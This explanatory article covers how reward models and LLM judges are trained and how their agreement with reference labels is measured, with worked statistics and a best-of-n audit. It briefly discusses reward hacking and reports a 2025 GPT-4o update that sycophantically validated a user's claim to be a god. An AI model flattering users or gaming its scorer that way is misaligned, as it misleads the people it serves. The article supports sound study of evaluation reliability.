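# Validating reward models and LLM judges before optimising against them

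## What reward models and LLM judges are, and how their scores are used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for how good the answer is. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers where someone preferred one to the other. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model that developers prompt, or sometimes fine-tune, to score or compare answers. The word "scorer" covers both, and the "policy" is the language model whose answers they score. Scorers replace human raters, who are slow and expensive. Before relying on a scorer, developers usually compare its scores with reference labels, such as human ratings, correctness checks or a stronger model's verdicts, and summarise the agreement in a single number.

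Suppose a team has an LLM judge that scores a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100. The team tests it on a few thousand answers that people have already rated and finds that its scores correlate with the ratings at about 0.5, which the team considers decent. The team then has the chatbot write four answers to every question and shows users the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran a version of this case on 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 as the judge. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing by score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over random choice. The correlation was accurate, but it pooled all prompts together, while the choice depended on differences between answers to the same prompt.

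### Training a reward model on preferences

Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that these labels can come from people, known correct answers or another language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

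To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The new layer computes this number as a weighted sum over the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, a list of 4,096 numbers in a model like LLaMA 7B. Training then adjusts the whole network so that its scores predict the preferences.

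The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives GPT-4's answer 1.5 and Flan's answer 0.5, the difference is 1, which the formula turns into a 73% chance that a rater prefers GPT-4's answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual preference. If the rater preferred GPT-4's answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and it adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks in the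 wrong order.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so training does not determine the general level of the scores for each prompt. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily a better answer than tax advice that scores 1. The size of a difference reflects how reliably raters prefer one answer to the other, and does not directly measure how much better it is. A clumsy sentence that every rater notices can lower an answer's score more than a serious factual error that most of them miss.

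### The forms of LLM judging

An LLM judge needs only instructions, not preference data. The instructions take a few standard forms. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the judge must explain its reasoning before rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For factual questions, the prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps where the judge's knowledge is unreliable.

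In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These comparisons resemble the data developers use to train reward models, and they don't require the judge to keep to a consistent numerical scale. But comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 calls, whereas pointwise scoring takes 16. The developer also needs a rule for turning the verdicts into a ranking, such as counting wins.

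A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, and the judge often gives a yes or no on each. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says this removes the need to compare outputs directly or calibrate a numerical scale. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the total as a weighted sum, with each criterion's score multiplied by its weight. A rubric for the question about the South African president might give three points for naming Ramaphosa, one for warning that the office may have changed hands, and one for keeping to a single sentence. GPT-4's two-sentence answer would get 4 out of 5, and "Jacob Zuma" would get 1 for its length.

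As that stray point shows, anyone can look up where a rubric score came from, but the weights are the developer's guesses about what matters, and a policy can earn points on the easy criteria while failing the important one. The rubric's layout can also affect the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that when a rubric lists several possible scores, models tend to favour options at particular positions in the list.

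### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, also called reranking. The policy samples n answers to a prompt, the scorer scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so a developer can add it to almost any model, but the system must generate and score n answers for every one that a user gets.

The judge has to score the best answer in a batch above the others. Adding ten points to every score in the batch wouldn't change which answer is picked, and neither would confusing the third-best answer with the fourth. Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average. Such a judge might still be very good at telling which prompts generally get good answers, but that doesn't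 help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the scorer scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then writes the answers for the next round. When the scorer is based on human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

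A policy that maximised the score alone could drift into text that no sensible model would write but that happens to score well. The standard protection is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, typically the policy as it was before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise is then

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

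where β sets the strength of the penalty. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on RLHF, describes how developers estimate the divergence in practice: they take the log-probability of each sampled answer under the policy and subtract its log-probability under the reference model. If these are −40 and −46, the difference is 6, and the policy has become about 400 times as likely as the reference model to write that answer. With β at 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used in most of their training runs, the penalty is 0.3. The move pays only if it raises the score by more than that.

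This objective can amplify small scoring errors. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If β is 0.05, overrating an answer by 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to an equally good answer by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7. A real run may stop well short of the ideal solution, but it moves in that direction. The size of score differences therefore matters as well as their order, and a smaller β magnifies their effect.

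The penalty is no longer universal. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, that the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 omit it, and that many recipes for tasks with checkable answers never had it. He considers checkable rewards much less prone to this kind of exploitation than reward models. A team that copies such a recipe but replaces the answer checker with an LLM judge is training without the penalty where it is most needed.

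Most training algorithms do not use the raw score. They ask whether an answer did better than expected for its prompt. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to supply that expectation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath project and its later large-scale use to DeepSeek-R1, drops the additional network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an "advantage":

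advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the top answer more probable and the bottom one less probable. Scores of 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9 would give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a small fluctuation in the judge's scoring the same weight as a large difference in quality. If all four scores are equal, they provide no training signal. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, explains that GRPO adds the KL term directly to the training loss rather than to the scores.

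*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trains a model on scores from an LLM judge. The paper's pipeline turns documents into questions with weighted rubrics. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers without seeing the source passage. A fixed judge that has both the passage and the rubric scores the answers, and GRPO uses those scores to update the policy. This training improved the model on rubric tasks it had not trained on and on outside reasoning benchmarks.

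As in best-of-n, the scorer has to get differences between answers to the same prompt right, but it has to do so for every batch in the run while the policy producing the answers keeps changing. Answers sampled from the current policy are called on-policy. By the end of training, they may look quite unlike anything in the data the developer used to validate the scorer.

### Model iteration

Developers also use scores to guide model iteration, without training on them. They change something, such as the training data or the system prompt, and run the old and new versions on the same prompts. They then average the scores or count pairwise wins, keep the better version, and repeat. The crucial comparison is between the two models' averages over many prompts.

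Many scoring errors do not affect the comparison between two versions of a model. For example, a judge that overrates both by five points leaves the difference between them unchanged. But if the judge gives five extra points to long answers and the new version writes longer ones, the apparent improvement may come entirely from those extra points. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of the same course that the Olmo 3 team had to choose between checkpoints, and released one with better results in maths, code and reasoning over others that maximised LLM-judged chat scores.

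### Measuring with a score and optimising against it

A scorer can be accurate enough for measuring a model's quality and still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose a judge's errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 10 points, and are independent across answers. The average score over 400 answers will then be off by only about half a point, which is accurate enough to estimate how good the model is.

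If the same judge picks the best of 16 equally good answers and its errors are bell-shaped, the winning score will on average be about 18 points above the answer's true quality, because the judge picks the answer with the largest error in its favour. The real gain is zero. If the answers' true quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner's score will on average be about 25 points above the mean, and half of that will be real gain. Random noise of this kind therefore makes selection less useful but not harmful.

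Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because a policy can learn the pattern. If a scorer overrates confident or long-winded answers, reinforcement learning will make such answers more common, and this is hard to predict from the scorer's average error on the original data. Liu and colleagues state formally that average accuracy does not bound the loss that matters, which is the loss in true quality at the answer the optimiser selects. As the policy changes, it can also produce answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, where nobody has checked the scorer. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores through flaws in the scorer instead of through better answers. Overoptimisation occurs when further pursuit of the score makes true quality stall or fall.

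Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy also scores well on new prompts, so testing on held-out prompts does not expose the problem if the same scorer is used.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in writing on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular wording, which Lambert credits to Keith Hoskin (1996), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For scorers, the regularity is the agreement between scores and quality. The developer established this agreement on answers that had not yet been optimised for high scores. Optimisation changes the mix of answers, and the agreement may not hold for the new mix.

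An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 showed how this can happen in a product. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it outweighed the main rewards during reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, the new model did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in A/B tests. But it also validated nearly anything people told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release. Expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt off", but the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

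## Reference labels and agreement statistics

Validating the same scorer can give different results depending on whether the reference labels are human ratings, correctness checks or a stronger model's verdicts. Human ratings also depend on whether the team asks specialists or cheaper crowdworkers.

### Whose judgement the labels record

SummEval provides separate expert and crowdworker ratings for 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as an LLM judge to score the same summaries. Depending on the criterion, its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. A developer could truthfully report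 either result as the judge's "correlation with human ratings".

Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't clicking at random. The judge also wasn't too weak to predict their ratings, because the experts' average predicted them no better than the judge did. As Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never passed 0.06.

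Sixteen summarisation systems had each summarised the same 100 articles, so Narayanan could calculate how much of the variation in the experts' and crowdworkers' ratings was due to the system and how much to the article. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings. A team would therefore have learned almost nothing from the crowdworkers about which system wrote better summaries, however well they agreed with each other.

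The results may not mean that experts are simply better raters, because the two panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated twice and could see each other's first scores during the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right. This is one dataset, though professional translators and crowdworkers also ranked systems quite differently in earlier machine translation work. Most datasets merge all their raters into one average, so nobody can use them to compare expert and crowdworker ratings.

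Correctness labels measure something different from preference labels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, whose labels are people's preferences between two chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench results were so close that a small difference could move a judge several places, but the two models were far apart on JudgeBench. A team that picks its judge by agreement with users' preferences may therefore get one that is poor at spotting wrong answers in mathematics.

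When a stronger model provides the reference labels, agreement measures how closely the scorer matches that model. If both overrate confident answers, their shared error counts as agreement. These labels are useful for a first look at many answers, but the team still needs people or correctness checks to measure how often the stronger model is wrong.

### How disagreement between annotators limits the result

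Even a perfect judge cannot fully match labels that are partly noise. If each answer's average rating is its true quality plus random rater error, the reliability R is the share of the variance in these averages that comes from true quality. A judge that knew the true quality exactly would have a correlation of √R with the average ratings, and no judge could be expected to do better.

A team can estimate R from how well its raters agree. If the ratings of two single raters correlate at R₁, the average of k raters has a reliability of

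R = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

For the SummEval experts, Narayanan puts R₁ at 0.45 for relevance. With three experts, R is 0.71, so the highest correlation we can expect from a judge is √0.71, or about 0.84. With a single expert, it would be 0.67. The judge's correlation on relevance was 0.59, about 70% of the three-expert limit. Its correlation on consistency was slightly higher, at 0.61, but the experts agreed so well there that the limit was 0.98, and the judge reached only about 62% of it.

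This correction assumes that the raters make their errors independently. SummEval's experts did not, since they saw each other's scores before the second round. Their agreement on a standard measure rose from 0.41 to 0.71. They may have corrected some slips and deferred to each other in other cases, and the formula does not separate the two effects. A high R also does not mean that the raters measured the right thing. The crowdworkers' averages had a reliability of about 0.83, but the judge's correlation with them was only about 0.04 after correction.

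Disagreement between labellers limits a judge's measured accuracy most on tasks where specialists have no settled standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If each researcher independently picks the truly better proposal with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% then implies that q is about 62%, so a judge that always picked the better proposal would have matched only about 62% of those labels.

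To improve the labels, the team had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then looked only at judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. This raised agreement with researchers outside the discussion to 68%. For the final benchmark, the team also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points out of five and limited how often one proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers' scores gave the same order as the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and most of the other models were close to 50%.

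Models could score above 77%. The other researchers' scores contain errors too, and by the same formula a perfect judge would match the labels about 87% of the time if both sets of judgements were equally reliable. The 92 pairs are also unusually clear cases. A judge that screens all incoming proposals will have to assess many that researchers cannot agree on, and its accuracy on the clear cases is little guide to its accuracy on those.

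Transcripts of the discussions suggest why more raters would help only up to a point. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a second reading or a larger panel can fix. They attribute another 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. If one researcher cares most about novelty and another about tractability, their average score represents neither view, and a judge that closely matched either researcher could still show only mediocre agreement with the average.

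The best model's accuracy also depended on the type of pair, which the overall score doesn't show. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Since its overall score was 60%, it must have been wrong on most of the 18 pairs that shared a question. On those pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that.

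### From raw agreement to kappa

When labels are categories, such as good and bad, the simplest statistic is raw agreement, also called exact match: the share of answers to which the judge and the reference give the same label. Suppose people and a judge have both labelled 100 answers, with this result:

| | Judge says good | Judge says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say good | 74 | 6 | 80 |
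| People say bad | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 74 + 8 = 82 out of 100. That sounds respectable, but a judge that called every answer good would have reached 80. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if the judge handed out its 86 "good" and 14 "bad" labels without looking at the answers. Both labels would be "good" with probability 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688 and both would be "bad" with probability 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028, for a total of 0.716. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or 0.37. It would be 0 for a judge that called everything good and 1 for a perfect judge.

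Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement in the table is 0.18. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (166 good and 34 bad) differ, which is 0.284. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.18/0.284, again 0.37. With two raters and simple categories, alpha and kappa are usually close. Alpha also works with more than two raters, and on a rating scale it can treat 1 against 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 against 5.

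Raw agreement and kappa both depend on the share of good answers in the set as well as on the judge. The judge in the table approves 92.5% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. If it kept exactly those rates on a set where half the answers were good, raw agreement would fall to 66% and kappa to 0.33. On a set where 95% were good, raw agreement would rise to 90% while kappa would fall to 0.23. Reporting the two approval rates next to the summary figure lets readers estimate agreement and kappa for a different mix of answers.

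Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for all 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa. The judge with the best kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. They call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. The benchmark allows three labels: first answer better, second answer better, or tie. If all three are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and raw agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.78, but the paper gives about 0.48. This is probably because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people labelled as ties, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would fit raw agreement of about 65% with ties included, so much of the gap seems to come from computing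 the two statistics on different sets of comparisons. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is always the preferred one, raw agreement exceeded kappa by only about 10 points on average. It still overstates how well a judge performs there, but by much less than the MT-Bench figures suggest.

### Correlations for numerical scores

For numerical scores, the usual statistic is Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the judge's scores and the reference ratings follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of answer pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the reference ratings, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

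Suppose people rate four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge scores them 70, 72, 74 and 95. The judge ranks the answers in the same order as people do, so Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau are both 1, but Pearson's correlation is 0.86 because the last score jumps. If the judge swapped its top two scores, Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.8 and Kendall's tau to 0.67. Swapping the bottom two instead would lower both by the same amount, but only swapping the top two would make a best-of-four system return the wrong answer. A correlation pooled over many prompts also mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt.

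None of the three statistics changes if a judge adds the same number of points to every score. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a test in which the small open model Llama-3-8B scored answers an average of 23 points higher than human raters did on a 100-point scale. A uniform error of that size would not affect a ranking, but it would let many bad answers past a fixed pass mark. A team that uses a pass mark should therefore also report the average difference between the judge's scores and the reference ratings.

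### Why consistent scores can still be wrong

Checking whether a judge agrees with itself is much easier than checking whether it agrees with people, because the team only has to run the judge again. Tiwari had two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain these low correlations, since the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. The judges were small and the answers came from a very weak chatbot, so the results may not hold for stronger systems.

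In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students and three frontier models rated GPT-5.4's analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. These stronger judges were also internally consistent but only weakly aligned with the students.

A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first will give the same verdict every time but ignore quality. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, these figures were 4% and 2%. The swap test needs no reference labels, so there is little reason to omit it.

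Averaging several scores of the same answer reduces random error, but not the repeatable errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Poor consistency still matters, because a judge whose scores vary a lot between runs cannot agree closely with any reference. Averaging may help such a judge.

### Coefficients that describe the answers

Some reliability statistics need only one set of the judge's verdicts and no reference labels. One of them is KR-20, which Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson published in 1937 for school tests. It applies to checklists in which the marker decides yes or no for each element. With K elements,

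KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the elements' variances / variance of the total scores)

KR-20 is high when some answers satisfy most elements and others very few, because the total scores then vary widely. If all the answers are equally good, KR-20 is near zero even when every verdict is correct, because the totals differ only by chance.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions by including or omitting statements from a ten-point checklist, so the correct verdicts were known without human raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable. KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. Someone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have called Haiku mediocre, even though a flawless marker would have got practically the same value.

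The near-identical values were partly luck. Haiku's errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised KR-20. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, it would have been about 0.47. The spread in answer quality affects KR-20 much more. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at Haiku's actual 4.72% and varied only this spread, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A team could raise its judge's apparent reliability just by adding some very good and very bad answers to the test set.

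Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, to show what an error-free marker would get. The judge's errors are more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite first.

### How many labels an audit needs

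If a judge's true agreement with the reference is 80%, a random sample of 100 answers gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The margin falls to 4 points with 400 answers and 2 points with 1,600, because halving it takes four times as many labels. For a model that guesses on the 92 pairs in TASTE, the margin is about 10 points around an expected score of 50%, so a model has to score above roughly 60% before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation.

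Estimating a correlation takes a similar number of labels. If a team measures a correlation of 0.5 on 50 answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68. With 300 answers the range is 0.41 to 0.58, and with 1,000 it is 0.45 to 0.55. Fifty labels are therefore enough to identify a useless judge but not to distinguish a decent one from a good one.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, but sixteen summaries of the same article are not, because an article that is hard to judge may make all sixteen scores inaccurate. Narayanan therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole articles. Zhu did the same with questions, though only 13 remained in the usable data. A team with a fixed budget usually learns more from adding prompts than from adding answers to the same prompts.

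Estimates for rare kinds of answers can be imprecise because few of them get labelled. In the table above, people called only 20 of the 100 answers bad, so the estimate that the judge approves 60% of bad answers has a margin of error of about 21 points. If the team cares about this rate, it should label more answers that are likely to be bad, and leave these extra answers out when it calculates overall agreement.

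A team with a fixed budget also has to choose how many raters score each answer. In the expert ratings of relevance, two single raters correlate at 0.45. For a judge that would correlate at 0.7 with error-free ratings, the corrected correlation has a margin of error of about 0.13 with one rating for each of 300 answers, and about 0.15 with three ratings for each of 100 answers. Rating more answers is slightly better here, provided a second rater scores enough of them to estimate how reliable a single rating is.

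A team can also reduce the number of labels it needs by choosing which answers to label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) have the judge and several other language models score every answer in the pool. They compute how well the judge agrees with the other models over the whole pool, which requires no human labels. They then draw 20 random subsets, each the size that people will label, and calculate the same agreement within each. People label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the whole pool. The other models' scores are used only to choose the subset, and the final estimate compares the judge's scores with the human labels.

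The method works if a subset that is representative of the judge's agreement with other models is also representative of its agreement with people. Unell and colleagues tested this on pools of 300 answers with 15 sets of human ratings, treating each of five models in turn as the judge and labelling between 5 and 50 answers. The estimate's average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. In one medical dataset, 25 labels gave the same accuracy as 50 randomly selected ones, which saves $1,041.67 if each label takes five minutes and a specialist charges $500 an hour.

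Metric Match beats random choice on average, but it came closer to the true value in only 53.8% of individual trials. Its advantage was largest with very few labels. The usual margins of error assume a random sample, which Metric Match does not use. It is therefore more useful for an early look, with few labels, at several candidate judges than for a final check that needs a reliable margin of error.

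### What a measured agreement establishes

An audit with enough labels shows how closely a scorer reproduces the judgements of a particular panel on answers like the ones in the sample. If the team plans to rely on a judge's verdicts about individual answers, that is enough to reject one that falls far short of what the raters' own reliability allows. Comparing averages can require less agreement. In the legal study by Raina and colleagues, the model judges aligned only weakly with the students. The judges' average scores still put the three prompts in the same order as the students' averages for both comprehensiveness and conciseness, though with only three prompts that could easily be luck.

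A labelled sample also lets a team correct for the judge's known errors. Suppose that the judge in the table approves 80% of a new batch of answers. It approves 92.5% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, so the share of good answers in the batch is

(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.925 − 0.60) = 0.62

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge actually approves 40% of bad answers, which is within the margin of error for a sample of 20, the corrected estimate becomes 76%.

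The error rates also have to stay the same on the new answers, and optimising against the judge can change them. Suppose a policy learns during training to write bad answers that the judge approves 90% of the time, and half of its answers are now bad. The judge will approve 91% of all answers, and the corrected estimate will put the share of good answers at 96%.

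## Checking a judge that will pick the best of several answers

Best-of-n does not change the policy, so a fixed judge scores much the same kinds of answers in use as in a well-designed audit. The team can therefore measure directly how much better the judge's picks are than answers chosen at random. This requires several answers to each prompt and a reference label for each answer.

### The steps of the audit

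The team first collects candidates in the way the deployed system will produce them, with the same model, system prompt, sampling settings and n, and with prompts drawn at random from real use. It then labels all the candidates for each prompt, because any answer it left out might be the best one. The judge scores the same answers. Suppose there are two prompts with four answers each, and both labels and scores run from 0 to 100:

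| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, labels | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Easy prompt, scores | 85 | 85 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Hard prompt, labels | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Hard prompt, scores | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 55 |

Over all eight answers, the scores and labels have a global correlation of 0.95. The team then subtracts each prompt's average from its labels and scores. The easy prompt's labels become +10, 0, 0 and −10, and its scores become 0, 0, +5 and −5. The correlation between these differences over both prompts, called the within-prompt correlation, is 0.67. The global correlation is higher mainly because the judge gave the easy prompt's answers higher scores.

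The tie rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that get equal scores. In the example, 4 of the 12 pairs (33%) tie. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the judge picks the answer with the best label, if the system breaks ties at random. The judge picks a wrong answer for the easy prompt and has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one for the hard prompt, so its top-1 accuracy is 17%. Choosing at random would give 25%.

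Finally, the team calculates recovery:

recovery = (average label of the judge's picks − average label of random picks) / (average label of the best answers − average label of random picks)

The judge's pick has a label of 80 for the easy prompt and 43.3 on average for the hard one, for an overall mean of 61.7. Picking at random would average 60 and always picking the best answer would average 70, so recovery is 1.7/10, or 17%. Recovery is positive, even though top-1 accuracy is below chance, because the judge avoided the worst answer on both prompts. The low scores it gave those two answers also account for most of the within-prompt correlation, so a judge can have a respectable within-prompt correlation and still be poor at finding the best answer.

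Estimating recovery takes many prompts. With all 5,000 prompts in the GPT-5 study, Landesberg could estimate it to within about 2 percentage points. With labels for a random tenth of the prompts, the estimate was 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%. Concentrating the labels on prompts where the judge's top two scores were close gave a less precise estimate than choosing prompts at random.

### Results for a GPT-5 judge

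The study's prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Two of the four candidates for each prompt came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one came from that model with a different system prompt, and one came from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 had to return a single whole number from 0 to 100, based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, without explanation.

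The global correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. Its top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for random choice. When one answer's label was 10 points higher than another's for the same prompt, GPT-5 scored it only 1.8 points higher on average.

Other figures in the paper imply that the average label, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.76 for random picks, 0.78 for GPT-5's picks and 0.85 for the best answers. Writing and scoring four answers instead of one therefore gained about 0.02 out of a possible 0.09. A team should report this absolute gain alongside recovery, because even a high recovery may not justify the extra work if the candidates are nearly equal in quality.

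### How prompt averages raise the global correlation

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Differences between answers to the same prompt made up the remaining 26% and 19%. With these shares, we can split the global correlation into two parts:

global correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × correlation of prompt averages + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

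The second part is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from the prompt averages, which must correlate at about 0.53. Landesberg does not give this breakdown, but it follows from the published shares. Even if GPT-5 had been unable to tell apart any two answers to the same prompt, its global correlation would still have been 0.41.

Very different judges could have produced the same global correlation of 0.47. With these variance shares, a judge that matched the labels perfectly within each prompt, and so had a recovery of 100%, would score 0.47 if its prompt averages correlated with the labels' averages at only 0.32. A judge with no ability to rank answers to the same prompt would have a recovery of zero, but it would also score 0.47 if its prompt averages correlated with the labels' at 0.61. Landesberg proves more generally that any global correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible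 with any level of recovery.

A scorer that gave every answer its prompt's average label would have a global correlation of √0.81, or 0.90, but a recovery of zero. Researchers in machine translation have built real scorers of this kind. They validate automatic metrics for translation quality against human ratings, much as other teams validate LLM judges. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues designed "sentinel" metrics to test the validation methods. These metrics are trained on human ratings but given only part of the information. One takes only the source text as input, so it gives every translation of that text the same score.

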